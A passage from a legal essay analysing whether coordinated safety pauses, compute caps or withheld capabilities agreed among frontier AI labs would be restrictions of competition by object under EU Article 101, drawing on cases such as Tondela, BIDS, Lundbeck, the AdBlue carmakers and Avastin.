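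The most recent of these cases applied the rule to football again, this time in the market for players. Under FIFA's transfer rules, a club that hired a player who had ended his contract without just cause was jointly liable for the compensation he owed, and was presumed to have encouraged him to leave. The midfielder Lassana Diarra challenged the rules after a dispute with Lokomotiv Moscow. FIFA argued that they kept contracts, and therefore teams, stable. In October 2024 the Court found that the rules restricted competition between clubs by object and could be justified only under Article 101(3).

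All three judgments concern aims most people would respect, but the first two were about price fixing, and the third was about what the Court regarded as close to a general ban on recruiting other clubs' players. None dealt with an agreement to delay a product because it might be dangerous. They settle what follows once a court finds a restriction by object, but not whether a joint pause is one.

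### What this changes for a joint pause

Suppose three labs agree not to release any model that fails a test for hacking ability until they have added a safeguard. If a court treated this as a possible restriction by effect, the authority would first have to prove that customers were worse off because of it. The labs could then argue that preventing attacks is a public-interest aim, that acting separately would not have worked because each feared losing customers to the others, and that the limit ended as soon as the safeguard was ready. The court would have to address each argument, and might accept them.

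If the court found a restriction by object, the authority would not need to prove the loss, and the labs could not make those three arguments under Wouters. They could still seek an Article 101(3) exemption, but they would have to present safety as an efficiency gain that users share.

The labs would therefore put most of their effort into contesting the classification. They would present safety as part of the agreement's context, or as one of its objective aims, to raise doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature. The clubs in *Tondela*, the 2026 case on hiring during the pandemic, had some success with a similar argument. Since 2023 a finding of restriction by object has also ruled out public-interest justifications under Article 101(1). That gives an authority another reason to classify a doubtful agreement as a restriction by object, and makes it more important that judges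 read the category narrowly.

Even if the agreement were not a restriction by object, the labs might not be able to use the Wouters route. The Court describes it as applying "in particular" to rules of professional and sporting associations, and lawyers dispute whether it covers ordinary commercial firms without regulatory powers.

### Does one label decide too much?

Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, another post on the same blog, calls the exclusion "a wholly unnecessary move". It would instead treat a finding of object as one factor in judging proportionality, so that a more harmful agreement needs a stronger justification. The Commission took that approach in its 2017 decision against the ISU. The author makes this criticism despite having represented the complainants, who won against the ISU.

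The post makes two main objections. The first is that a court must now decide definitively whether an agreement restricts competition by object or by effect before it can ask whether the agreement falls under Article 101(1), given its aim. The second is that the cases where a public interest most needs weighing against harm to competition may be those where the Court has ruled out the test designed for that. Both objections apply with some force to a joint pause, because its classification is uncertain and the public interest at stake could be very large.

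The Court has also faced criticism for how it explained the change. It said that the exclusion was already "implicitly but necessarily apparent" from an earlier case about motorcycle races in Greece. But in 2017, in its first judgment on the Bulgarian lawyers' fees, it had said that a decision with the object or effect of restricting competition does not necessarily fall within the prohibition, and told the national court to examine the aim. In *Em akaunt BG* it explained that it had meant this only if the national court found a restriction by effect. Stephen Weatherill, a scholar of EU law, called this a "shameless re-writing" in a comment under the blog post, and saw growing scepticism about private regulators in the new cases. His reading of the 2017 judgment seems right, but the present rule is still binding. The Court laid it down in its Grand Chamber, the fifteen judges who hear its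 most important cases, and has repeated it since.

Wolters Kluwer's post on the notaries' case defends the rule, warning that admitting price fixing to the Wouters route would open a "Pandora's box" of supposed public interests. Almost any cartel can claim to serve a public interest. The post adds that telling object from effect is not so hard with the help of economics, and that legislation is usually a better way to pursue general interests than competition law. This is persuasive for minimum fees, because a professional body can easily claim that they protect quality, and its members profit from them.

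This argument is less persuasive for a pause that costs every participant revenue, though even that is uncertain, since a leading lab may gain more from a slower race than it loses in sales. The claim that classification is manageable is also weakest here. Economists know how price fixing affects customers, but they know much less about the effects of three labs holding back a model until it passes a test. The preference for legislation fits Amodei's request for a statute, but a statute would not help labs that wanted to act together next month.

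## Is delaying a model, capping compute or withholding a capability a limitation of output?

A court classifying a joint pause would first look at what the labs had agreed to do, which might be to delay a release, cap compute or withhold a capability. EU authorities and courts have found restrictions by object in roughly similar agreements among drug companies, beef processors and carmakers. How far those cases apply to AI labs depends on why the agreements were harmful.

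### The words of the treaty

Article 101(1)(b) TFEU covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", as the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted it in its 2026 judgment on the Portuguese football clubs. All three kinds of lab agreement fit this wording fairly easily. A release limit temporarily restricts what reaches the market. A compute cap restricts investment, because labs would buy fewer chips for training or use them for something else, and it restricts technical development if more computation would have produced a better model. Labs that withhold a capability limit the technical development that customers can use. Because the provision also covers "control", it would apply if labs agreed to take turns releasing models, even if customers ended up with as many models as before.

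An agreement that falls within the list in Article 101(1) is not necessarily a restriction by object, since the list also covers restrictions by effect. But labs would gain little by arguing that their agreement falls outside the list. The Irish beef processors, whose case is the closest precedent for a compute cap, argued that "limit production" means reducing a market's total output, not the output of a few firms that choose to leave. The Court replied that the list is not exhaustive and examined what the agreement was designed to do.

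A beef processor's output is a quantity of meat. An AI lab's output is harder to measure, because once a model exists the lab can serve it to as many customers as its chips can handle. Delaying a release does not create a shortage, because customers can keep using the previous model, but they lose the chance to buy a better one. The case against the labs would therefore depend on treating innovation as something firms compete on.

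Competition authorities already treat such restraints as limitations of output. An opinion piece in the Catalan newspaper El Món applies Article 101(1)(b) to Amodei's proposal and points out that the Commission's guidelines regard innovation as a parameter of competition, like price or quantity. According to the piece, a pact between labs might never raise prices, but the harm might be that models arrive six months later, investment and experimentation fall, and a new technology is less likely to displace today's leaders. The Commission has acted on such concerns in merger cases. In 2017 it let the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merge only if DuPont sold much of its pesticide business, including its worldwide research organisation, partly because it expected the merged firm to innovate less.

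Lawyers and commentators outside the EU make much the same distinction. A column in the Mexican newspaper El Financiero accepts that labs may, with some care, share safety research, threat alerts and evaluation methods, but sees a problem with agreements that limit inputs or results, such as compute caps, moratoria on particular functions and concerted delays in deployment. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The paper concerns US law, under which judges ordinarily condemn competitors' agreements to limit output without hearing any justification for them. EU law has no identical rule, but it treats agreed limits on production with similar suspicion.

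### A compute cap and the Irish beef plan

In the late 1990s Ireland had far more capacity to slaughter cattle and bone meat than it needed. A 1998 study commissioned by the government and the industry recommended cutting the number of processors from 20 to between four and six, with those who stayed compensating those who left. A ministerial task force reached similar conclusions a year later. In 2002 the ten largest processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) to carry out the recommendation. The European Court of Justice described the plan in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society* (2008).

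The members intended to remove about 25% of processing capacity, equivalent to 420,000 cattle a year. Some firms would close, and the others would pay for the closures through a levy of €2 per animal up to their usual volume and €11 per animal above it. The departing firms would promise not to compete in Ireland for two years and not to use their land for beef processing for five. They would put their plants out of use or sell them outside the island of Ireland, though the remaining firms could buy the equipment as back-up or spare parts.

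The Irish Competition Authority asked the High Court to stop the plan in 2003. The High Court refused in 2006, holding that the prohibition did not cover it. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the plan restricted competition by object. The Court of Justice held that it did, mainly because the plan let competitors adopt a common policy of encouraging some of them to leave the market, whereas EU law requires each firm to decide its own policy independently. Without the plan, the firms could have improved their profits only by competing harder or by merging.

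The Court also objected to the plan's €11 levy and its limits on the abandoned plants. The levy would discourage the remaining firms from exceeding their usual volume, so some would probably freeze production. The limits would keep newcomers out, because building a new plant costs much more than taking over an old one. BIDS argued that the remaining firms could still meet all demand and would stay free to set their own output and prices, but this did not change the result.

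The European Commission (2008) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that agreements between competitors to restrict capacity or production are hardcore restrictions. The case went back to the Irish courts, which had to decide whether the plan qualified for an exemption. BIDS withdrew its claim in 2011, before the High Court had ruled, and agreed to pay a substantial part of the Irish competition authority's costs (CCPC, *Beef Industry Development Society investigation*, 2011).

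A compute cap resembles the €11 levy more than it resembles the closures. The levy made it expensive for a processor to grow beyond its usual volume, and a cap would forbid a lab to train beyond a fixed scale. If the labs set the cap near the largest training run that any of them had completed, those behind could catch up, but the leader could not use larger runs to move further ahead. All of them would save the cost of the next round of investment, much as the beef processors would have avoided a costly struggle over who survived. The labs could also agree on a counterpart to the limits on plants by promising to leave their spare chips idle instead of renting them to outsiders. That would keep scarce equipment from potential rivals, and a court would need little further evidence of an anticompetitive object.

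But the cap would not remove any competitor. The Court condemned the beef plan above all because it would change the structure of the market by paying firms to withdraw. The cap would in this respect be closer to the French bank-card fees, which the Court distinguished from the beef plan for that reason.

Training computation also differs from the capacity of a slaughter line, which produces the beef that customers buy. A training run produces a model once, and the lab then uses other computation to answer customers' requests. Under a cap on training runs, a lab could still buy as many chips as it wanted for serving customers. It could also improve its models with better algorithms, better data, or more computation when answering requests, so the cap might both reduce competition and shift it towards efficiency.

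How far labs would do this is a question about how firms respond to a rule, which the Court in Cartes Bancaires treated as part of the analysis of effects. BIDS therefore strongly supports an object finding against a cap on a lab's total compute, but only partly supports one against a cap on the size of a training run.

### A delayed release and the Lundbeck payments

Lundbeck, a Danish drug company, developed and patented the antidepressant citalopram. After the original protection ran out, it still held patents on ways of making the drug. Makers of generic medicines, which are cheaper copies with the same active ingredient, were preparing to enter the market. *Judgment of the General Court*, from one of the parallel EU cases, states that in 2002 Lundbeck obtained patents on a crystallisation process in several countries and made six agreements with generic companies. It also planned to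 launch a successor drug for the same patients by the end of that year or early in 2003.

Under the six agreements, four generic groups accepted payment to postpone their entry. According to Mewburn Ellis' *Patent Settlement Agreements with a “Pay for Delay” element*, the sums roughly matched the profit the generic makers expected from successful entry. The Commission fined the companies almost €150 million in total. The litigation ended in March 2021, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeals of a number of manufacturers* (2021).

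The companies argued that the generic makers were not competitors because Lundbeck's patents might have blocked them. The Court disagreed, since the process patents were not an insurmountable barrier to entry. It then had to distinguish these deals from ordinary patent settlements, in which a generic maker may agree to stay out because it thinks it would lose in court. As A&O Shearman's *Patent settlements and competition law guidance from Europe's top court* explains, the Court did not regard every payment for delay as a restriction by object. According to Stibbe's *Pay-for-delay saga ends with nothing new; but pharma quest continues*, a determining factor was whether the generic maker's net gain was large enough to discourage it from entering the market. In Lundbeck it was, and the courts found that the agreements' only purpose was to avoid competition on the merits.

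Novelty did not protect Lundbeck either. Kluwer Patent Blog's *EU General Court upholds Commission's landmark patent settlement agreement decision* (2016) reports that the General Court rejected the company's argument that the Commission should have relied on more robust experience, such as economic analysis or closer case law. In 2025 the Commission condemned the food-delivery firms Delivery Hero and Glovo for, among other things, agreeing not to hire each other's staff. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes this as the first no-poach case at EU level and reports that the Commission classed the agreement as a restriction by object. Labs could not defend a pause by arguing that it was the first of its kind.

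Like the Lundbeck agreements, an agreed release date would involve a promise not to sell a product until a certain time. The labs would be in a weaker position than the parties in Lundbeck on one point, because they already sell competing models and no patent blocks their sales. If the delayed models were finished, it would be clear that they would otherwise have reached the market. Each lab could keep earning from its existing model without having to respond to a better one, much as Lundbeck could keep selling citalopram without competition from cheaper copies.

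The similarity is weaker on who benefits. Lundbeck kept the market to itself and shared the gains with firms that stayed out. In a joint delay, every lab would hold back its own product, and the lab with the best unreleased model would lose the most. The harm is also less familiar. Generics generally lower the price of a medicine, so the effect of keeping them out is easy to predict. A new AI model is a different and possibly more expensive product, and courts have less experience of how a three-month delay affects customers.

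The Commission has condemned delays to better technology as well as to cheaper copies. Europe's truck makers coordinated their list prices and also agreed on when to introduce the technologies needed to meet stricter emission standards. In *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on fining Scania for participating in trucks cartel*, Vestager (2017) said the decision to fine Scania would help ensure that customers are offered such technology as soon as it is available. The truck makers' agreement on timing is closer to a joint release date than anything in Lundbeck. But it was part of a price cartel, so the case does not establish that an agreement on timing alone would be a restriction by object.

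### A withheld capability and the carmakers

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Many diesel cars remove much of these gases through selective catalytic reduction, which injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue generally removes more of the gases but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills, so manufacturers have a reason to limit how much the car uses.

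From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. According to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition*, a copy of the Commission's press release, they colluded to avoid competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology was available.

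In July 2021, the Commission fined car manufacturers a total of €875,189,000. Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, as Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) reports. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it received full immunity under the leniency programme, which rewards firms that report cartels. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes that this was the first time the Commission had prohibited a cartel solely because it restricted technical development. For this reason, the Commission reduced the fines by a further 20%.

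The legal reasoning appears in a letter that the Commission's competition department sent on the day of the decision (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). The carmakers' conduct was capable "by its very nature" of restricting competition on product characteristics, namely tank size, refill range and cleaning beyond regulatory requirements. It could therefore limit technical development and customer choice. The Commission classed it as a restriction by object under Article 101(1)(b), even though the carmakers had not agreed on prices, quantities or customers.

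Labs that agreed to sell only models without advanced hacking skills would be making a similar promise. They would have the technology, and some customers, such as firms that test their own networks for weaknesses, would want it. By agreeing on a common version, the labs would remove the risk that one of them wins those customers with a better model. OpenAI's November proposal to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people raises the same issue on a larger scale, because it concerns the overall quality of the product, whereas the carmakers remained free to compete on everything else about a car.

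The carmakers' case is weaker authority than the other two. All the companies settled and acknowledged their part in the cartel, so no EU court reviewed the Commission's reasoning. Insurance Journal's *EU Fines VW, BMW $1B for Colluding* (2021) reports that the Commission had narrowed the investigation to make sure its charges would succeed, and quotes Volkswagen's complaint that the Commission was "entering new judicial territory" by penalising technical cooperation. A lab that appealed could ask the EU courts to consider that reasoning for the first time.

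The labs could also point out that the carmakers withheld a feature that would have protected the public, while the labs would be withholding a capability that might harm it. Margrethe Vestager defended the fines partly by saying that Europe needed competition on managing car pollution to meet its climate and environmental goals. The Commission could not use that argument against labs that withheld a hacking tool. But the department's letter relied on the restriction of product characteristics and customer choice, and did not address whether the feature was good for society. Judged by its content alone, an agreement to limit a capability that customers want is similar enough for the same reasoning to apply.

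### What the carmakers could do together

The letter also lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter reflects the views of the Commission's staff and is not a Commission decision, but it explains why only some of the agreements between the same competitors about the same technology raised concerns. The AI examples in the table are suggestions, since the letter deals only with cars.

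| What the carmakers did together | Why the department had no concern | A possible equivalent for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each maker configured it separately for its own cars, and nothing showed that the platform made cleaning less effective | Shared testing software that each lab configures |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each stayed free to develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one safeguard |
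| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, which saved money | A common format for reporting incidents |
| Wrote requirements for parts | These were minimum standards, and each maker could ask for more | A minimum safety standard that labs may exceed |
| Discussed the quality of AdBlue | Producers could supply one product for all the cars | Quality standards for evaluation data |
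| Discussed warnings to refill | Customers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings, and a common system helped those who switched | Uniform warnings to users |
| Discussed a supply network | Cars needed somewhere to refill, and the makers shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form | Aggregated estimates of the demand for outside evaluators |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They limited it to influencing legislation and could not use it to coordinate market conduct | A joint proposal for a statute on pacing |

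The Commission also dropped its concerns about joint work on particle filters for petrol cars because it did not have enough evidence of an infringement. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (Yale Journal of Law & Technology, 2021) tests fourteen forms of AI cooperation against EU law and suggests ways to reduce any conflicts it finds.

In most of the approved cases, each company remained free to do better than the common standard, or the standard concerned something that customers did not base their choice on. For AI labs, however, a minimum standard for safety can also limit capability. Suppose five labs agree that no model on general sale may help users break into computer systems. Each lab is free to add stronger safeguards, as the carmakers were free to demand better parts. But if no known safeguard can stop such misuse, labs can meet the standard only by removing the capability, and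 the agreement has the same result as a promise to withhold it. A court examining the content of the agreement would have to know whether labs could meet the standard without removing the capability.

### The labs' counter-arguments

Labs would first point out that none of them pays another to wait. Payment was central to Lundbeck because it ruled out an innocent explanation. A generic maker that drops its plans without being paid may believe that the patent is valid, but one that receives about as much as it would have earned by entering the market has probably been paid to stay out. AI labs have no patent dispute to settle, so they could not offer the innocent explanation. Rivals who agree to limit supply do not normally need to pay each other, because each benefits from the others' restraint.

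The absence of payment still helps the labs a little, because each loses something by pausing and anyone alleging a cartel must explain what they gain. One answer is that existing models stay competitive for longer and the labs postpone expensive training. An authority would also check whether the labs were compensating each other in other ways. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so a change in the terms of such a deal at the time of a pause would attract attention.

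Labs might also argue that a pause of a few weeks or months is too short to harm competition by its nature. The Court rejected a similar argument in *BIDS*, where the plan restricted the use of land for five years and included a two-year ban on competing. It held that such time limits could matter at most for an exemption under Article 101(3). In *Expedia* (2012), it held that an agreement with an anticompetitive object that may affect trade between Member States restricts competition appreciably by its nature, whatever its concrete effects.

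The Portuguese clubs' agreement also does not suggest that a short duration is enough by itself, although it lasted only seven weeks. As Slaughter and May's *European Court of Justice rules on “no-poach” agreement between Portuguese football clubs* explains, the Court left the clubs only a narrow way to defend the agreement, which depended on the pandemic and their pro-competitive aim. Moreover, 90 days is a long time in AI. If the leading model changes every few months, a 90-day delay could take up much of the period in which a new model would have been ahead.

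A more substantial argument is that labs would still compete on price, reliability, customer service and the quality of their existing models. They might even cut prices if they could not attract customers with a new model. In Budapest Bank, which concerned a uniform card fee, the Court took seriously the possibility that an agreement on one term had intensified competition on others. If labs have evidence that they cut prices during earlier gaps between releases, they could use it to question whether a pause is harmful by nature.

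But rivals can restrict competition by object without ending all of it. The beef processors that stayed in the market would have remained free to set their prices and conditions of sale, and the carmakers still competed on almost every feature of their cars. In the Portuguese case it was enough, in principle, that the clubs restricted one essential parameter of competition, the recruitment of trained players. The capability of the newest model is probably just as essential to competition between frontier labs. The argument that labs would still compete in other ways is stronger for a narrow limit, such as withholding one hacking function, than for a pause on all new models.

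The labs' best argument concerns compute caps, because a cap on training does not limit how much AI anyone sells. This is not a complete answer, since Article 101(1)(b) covers investment and technical development as well as production, and the Commission's carmaker decision treats a limit on technical development as enough. But the carmakers agreed on features of the cars themselves, whereas a compute cap restricts an input that labs use long before they have a product. An authority would have to show that less training compute means worse models, and that labs could not make up the difference in other ways. The more evidence it needs for this, the harder it is to maintain that the cap is harmful by nature.

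### Which agreement is most exposed

On content alone, an agreement to delay finished models is the most vulnerable of the three to a finding of restriction by object. The restriction is explicit in its terms, since competitors with a product that customers want promise each other not to sell it before a certain date. What customers lose is clear without any theory about the technology. The Court of Justice has already found a restriction by object in promises to stay off a market for a limited time. Those promises came with payments, but an agreement between rivals to hold back supply is harmful with or without payment.

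The carmakers' conduct is probably the closest factual match for an agreement to withhold a capability, because they too could have sold something better and agreed not to. The Commission would be applying its own reasoning from that case, so labs under investigation might find this agreement almost as risky as a delay. They would have a better chance on appeal, since no EU court has tested that reasoning and a limit on one function leaves more competition intact than a delay does.

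A cap on the size of training runs is the least likely of these measures to be a restriction by object, because it affects customers least directly and labs could partly work around it. That would change if the cap covered all the computing a lab may use, including what it needs to answer customers' requests. The labs would then be limiting production capacity, which is one of the Court's primary examples of a restriction by object.

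## Does a genuine safety purpose take an agreement out of the object category?

Labs accused of restricting competition by object would argue that their purpose differed from that of the companies in earlier cases. Lundbeck paid rivals to stay off its market, and the German carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust, but the labs would be holding back a model because it might hurt people. If EU law gives that difference enough weight, even an agreed release date, the legally riskiest of their options, might fall outside the object category.

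### The argument from purpose

Put step by step, the strongest version of this reply is:

1. To classify an agreement, courts examine its objective aims as well as its content and context.
2. A safety pause aims to prevent harm that no lab bears in full. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer most of the damage and the lab that sold the model suffers little of it.
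3. Each lab would slow down if the others did, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers and makes nobody much safer. The agreement solves this collective-action problem.
4. Nobody has reliable experience of such agreements harming competition.
5. Courts must read the object category narrowly.
6. An authority must therefore prove that the pause had harmful effects. Even if it does, the labs can rely on the Wouters route, because only a finding of restriction by object closes it.

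Much of this argument describes the case law correctly. The Court of Justice does examine an agreement's aims, consider experience with that type of agreement and interpret the object category strictly. The argument depends mostly on what counts as an objective aim, which is easy to confuse with a sincere motive or a justification.

### Motive, aim and justification

One chief executive may sign a pause because she fears a disaster, and another because he wants three more months of sales from an old model. They sign the same text, and customers wait just as long for the new model. The signatories' motives, good or bad, therefore do not decide whether the agreement is a restriction by object.

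A court determines an agreement's objective aim, meaning what it is designed to achieve, from its terms and setting. In *Tondela*, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a judge could infer an anticompetitive aim from the wording of a pact between Portuguese football clubs, because a promise not to hire certain players is bound to weaken competition for players. Similarly, a judge would infer from a promise not to release a model before 1 March that the labs meant to stop competing with new models until then. Evidence about safety would not remove that inference. The labs would have to show that they also had another aim, of a kind the Court takes into account.

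Under Article 101, a justification is a reason for tolerating a restriction, and it is considered after the agreement has been classified, through the Wouters route or an exemption. Preventing attacks on hospitals is an obvious justification. The argument that a safety purpose takes an agreement out of the object category depends on considering that purpose earlier, during classification, as an objective aim.

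The Irish beef processors made a similar argument, since their plan responded to a real crisis of overcapacity. In paragraph 21 of its 2008 judgment, the European Court of Justice held that an agreement can restrict competition by object even if the parties also pursue legitimate objectives. Even if the processors had wanted only to remedy the crisis and not to restrict competition, their intention was irrelevant to whether the prohibition applied and could count only towards an exemption.

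On its face, this principle defeats the argument from purpose. The Court did not limit it to commercial aims, which weakens a lab's possible reply that overcapacity is a commercial problem and catastrophic risk is not. More recently, including in *Tondela*, the Court has said that the pursuit of legitimate objectives is "not decisive". This is milder than "irrelevant" and leaves open when such objectives might count in the parties' favour.

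### How the football clubs' aim came to count

The best answer so far comes from *Tondela*. When the pandemic stopped play, each division had ten rounds of matches left, and many players' contracts were due to expire on 30 June, before the season could end. Some players might also have ended their contracts because of the pandemic. Richer clubs could have hired these players, strengthening their own squads and weakening their opponents' in the middle of a competition. The hiring pact was meant to prevent this.

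In *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 15 May 2025*, Emiliou (2025) advised that no-poach agreements are generally restrictions by object but that the clubs' agreement in this case was not. The facts he set out include a March 2020 statement by the EU's competition authorities that businesses might need to cooperate during the health crisis. According to the law firm Bristows, his reasons were that the clubs acted in exceptional circumstances, that their agreement lasted only until the end of the season and covered only Portugal, and that its "genuine rationale" may have been to keep the league fair. Emiliou also observed that leagues differ from ordinary markets, because no club wants to drive out all its competitors and have nobody left to play.

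Emiliou also considered who would lose if rich clubs bought up the talent, according to *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements*, a Wolters Kluwer post by Giorgio Monti, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University. A predictable league would be worth less to supporters, sponsors and broadcasters, and investment might fall. Emiliou criticised the Portuguese authority for not giving a meaningful answer about how the pact harmed consumers.

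In April 2026 the Court agreed with him only in part. It accepted that the clubs could have had both an anticompetitive aim in recruitment and a pro-competitive one on the pitch. But it did not adopt his conclusion that the pact was not a restriction by object, and it did not mention the pact's short duration or limited territory as reasons for leniency. It told the Portuguese judges that they must classify such a pact as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context makes clear why they should not. A court must therefore give precise reasons whether it clears or condemns an agreement of this kind.

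Clifford Chance's *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* (2026) warns that reading the judgment as a sign that no-poach agreements can be lawful risks overstating what the Court did. Monti writes in Wolters Kluwer's *The Tondela Judgment* that few parties are likely to succeed with such claims, since they need evidence that their circumstances cast doubt on the anticompetitive object. He also points out that the Court did not explain what follows from finding two opposite aims. The authority might have to prove effects, or the judges might first have to ask whether the clubs could have protected the season in a less restrictive way.

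### Safety as a neutral aim

The most damaging passage for the labs is in the Court's response to the Portuguese authority and the Commission. The Court said that the clubs' situation was "fundamentally different" from one in which firms pursue an anticompetitive aim together with other aims that are "possibly legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint". An aim unrelated to competition therefore does not raise the doubt that the clubs' aim did.

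Safety looks neutral in this sense. A pause that prevents an attack on a power grid makes people safer, but it does not make labs compete harder, lower their prices or reach more customers. The labs might reply that a pause protects future competition, because a disaster would destroy the market or lead governments to ban the product. This is closer to what the clubs argued, but the clubs could point to matches that had already stopped and to a date on which contracts would expire. The labs would be relying on a disaster that might not happen and a political reaction that nobody can predict, and beef processors facing collapse could have made the same claim about saving their industry.

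A better version of the argument starts from customers. Buyers usually can't tell how carefully a lab has tested its model, so a careful lab bears the cost of testing without winning the customers who would pay for it. If labs agreed on what tests a model must pass, buyers could trust all the labs more and compare them more easily. That aim concerns competition, but it supports common tests and published results more than a promise to stop selling, because buyers can learn the results without any lab agreeing to wait for another.

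The line between pro-competitive aims and legitimate public interests is less clear than the Court suggests. Monti notes that in *Tondela* the Court treated the stability of squads as the pro-competitive aim when it discussed object and as the legitimate public interest when it discussed the Wouters route, and he can see no difference between the two. So a lab can at least try to describe its safety aim in terms of competition. But the Court accepted this for a sport in which stable squads make the contest worth watching, whereas customers can enjoy a model without rival labs releasing at the same pace.

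### Harm to people outside the market

The Court condemns cartels that cut production because they lead to poor allocation of resources, at the expense of business users and consumers. But when a product causes damage to third parties that neither its seller nor its buyers pay for, firms probably sell too much of it, and a fall in sales may improve the allocation of resources. If no lab bears the full harm from its models, a pause might make the market for AI work better, and the usual reason for presuming that such an agreement is harmful would be missing.

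The same reasoning would protect many cartels. If cigarette makers agreed to halve their production, fewer people would die, but prices would rise and the companies might keep the proceeds. Courts would have to measure the damage to third parties to tell a harmful cartel from a beneficial one, and the object category exists to avoid that kind of inquiry. Monti rejects this approach when discussing Emiliou's opinions: "We don't do total welfare in EU competition law." In his view, a restriction means harm in a relevant market, and broader benefits belong under Article 101(3).

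The US Supreme Court reached a similar result by different reasoning in a 1978 case that Felstead discusses. An association of engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks there may be merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The case does not bind EU courts, and the labs would not have to claim that all competition is dangerous. But they would still be asking judges to accept that competition over one important thing, the speed of release, does more harm than good, and EU law has usually left that decision to legislators.

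### Why a collective-action problem isn't enough

Felstead also cites a paper by Amanda Askell and others that calls the race on safety a collective-action problem. Every lab would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it gains by defecting. In the essay Felstead discusses, Anthropic says a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. Judging by how the labs describe their own incentives, the theory fits the facts reasonably well, including the failure of the 2023 open letter.

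But every cartel solves a collective-action problem too. Suppose two labs have each finished a model. If both release now, each earns 10. If both wait, each earns 14. If only one releases, it earns 18 and the other earns 4. Each lab earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 10 instead of 14. An enforceable agreement to wait lets each earn 14.

Waiting together could be worth 14 for different reasons. Each lab may be avoiding an accident that would drive away its customers. Or each may be selling its old model for another three months without having to cut the price. In that case the agreement is an ordinary cartel, and the purpose of competition law is to keep the labs at 10, because customers gain from that outcome. A court therefore has to know where the extra profit comes from, and it cannot infer this from each lab's willingness to slow down if the others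 did.

The Court's basic objection to coordination, that it replaces the risks of competition with cooperation, also applies. One of those risks for an AI lab is losing customers to a faster rival, and the labs want an agreement because it removes that risk.

The labs could draw on *Cartes Bancaires*, where the banks defended their fees as a response to free-riding. They could argue that a lab which skips safety work is also free-riding if it benefits from public trust in AI that only its more careful rivals maintain. This argument concerns free-riding among competitors within a market, so it is a better basis for an objective aim than the general benefit to society.

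The comparison with the French banks is a better argument for making labs contribute to safety testing than for a pause. The banks could issue as many cards as they liked if they paid. A comparable rule would make labs that do little testing pay towards the testing that others do. A ban on all releases goes further, because it also stops careful labs that already contribute. Judges later examined the evidence and rejected the banks' explanation, so labs would also have to prove that a careless rival lowers the return on safety work.

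*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats the race between labs as the reason for coordinating, and surveys legislative and regulatory reforms that could give labs safe harbours. Labs would need such reforms less if a safety purpose were enough to protect coordination under existing competition law.

### When the safety claim is itself the restriction

A court can also condemn competitors' statements about safety. Many doctors used Avastin, a cancer drug, to treat eye diseases, although it was not approved for that. Lucentis was approved for eye diseases and cost far more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-179/16* (2018) explains that Genentech, part of the Roche group, developed both drugs. Roche sold Avastin, while Novartis sold Lucentis under a licence. In 2014 the Italian competition authority fined Roche and Novartis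 more than €180 million in total, after finding that they had together exaggerated the dangers of using Avastin in the eye so that doctors would choose Lucentis.

In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it is a restriction by object for rivals to arrange to spread misleading information about one product's side effects "in a context of scientific uncertainty" (quoted by the Romanian law firm NNDKP) in order to reduce the competitive pressure that product puts on the other. The Italian Council of State upheld the fines in the case in 2019.

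The Court's concern, as the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2018) stresses, was that companies might exaggerate the likelihood of side effects, and it did not condemn honest warnings. But EU law made the company that held Avastin's authorisation responsible for reporting the drug's risks, so the Court reasoned that a competitor's involvement could be evidence that the two had some purpose other than drug safety. The AI Act similarly makes each provider responsible for assessing the risks of its own general-purpose model. If three labs jointly told regulators that a fourth company's freely downloadable model was too dangerous to release, an authority would look closely at their evidence and at what they stood to gain.

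A joint pause differs from the conduct in the Avastin case because the labs would restrain their own products. The case would become relevant if they justified the pause with a risk that their own tests did not support. Their safety claim would then count against them, and scientific uncertainty would not excuse it. Uncertainty about what a model can do is normal in AI, so a dispute over whether the labs exaggerated the risk would be hard to settle without expert evidence.

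The case also weakens an argument labs might make, that a release limit is a necessary part of a lawful joint testing programme. EU law allows a restriction that is objectively necessary for carrying out a wider agreement which does not itself harm competition. Van Bael & Bellis report that the Court refused to treat the communications about Avastin as an accessory to the Lucentis licence, because the licence did not need them. Similarly, a testing programme can usually go ahead while each lab decides for itself when to release.

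### What an emergency changes

Suppose an AI system breaks into several hospitals, and within a week four labs agree not to release any new model for two months. The labs could not rely on *Tondela* for an emergency exception, although the Court in that case told the Portuguese judges to take the pandemic into account.

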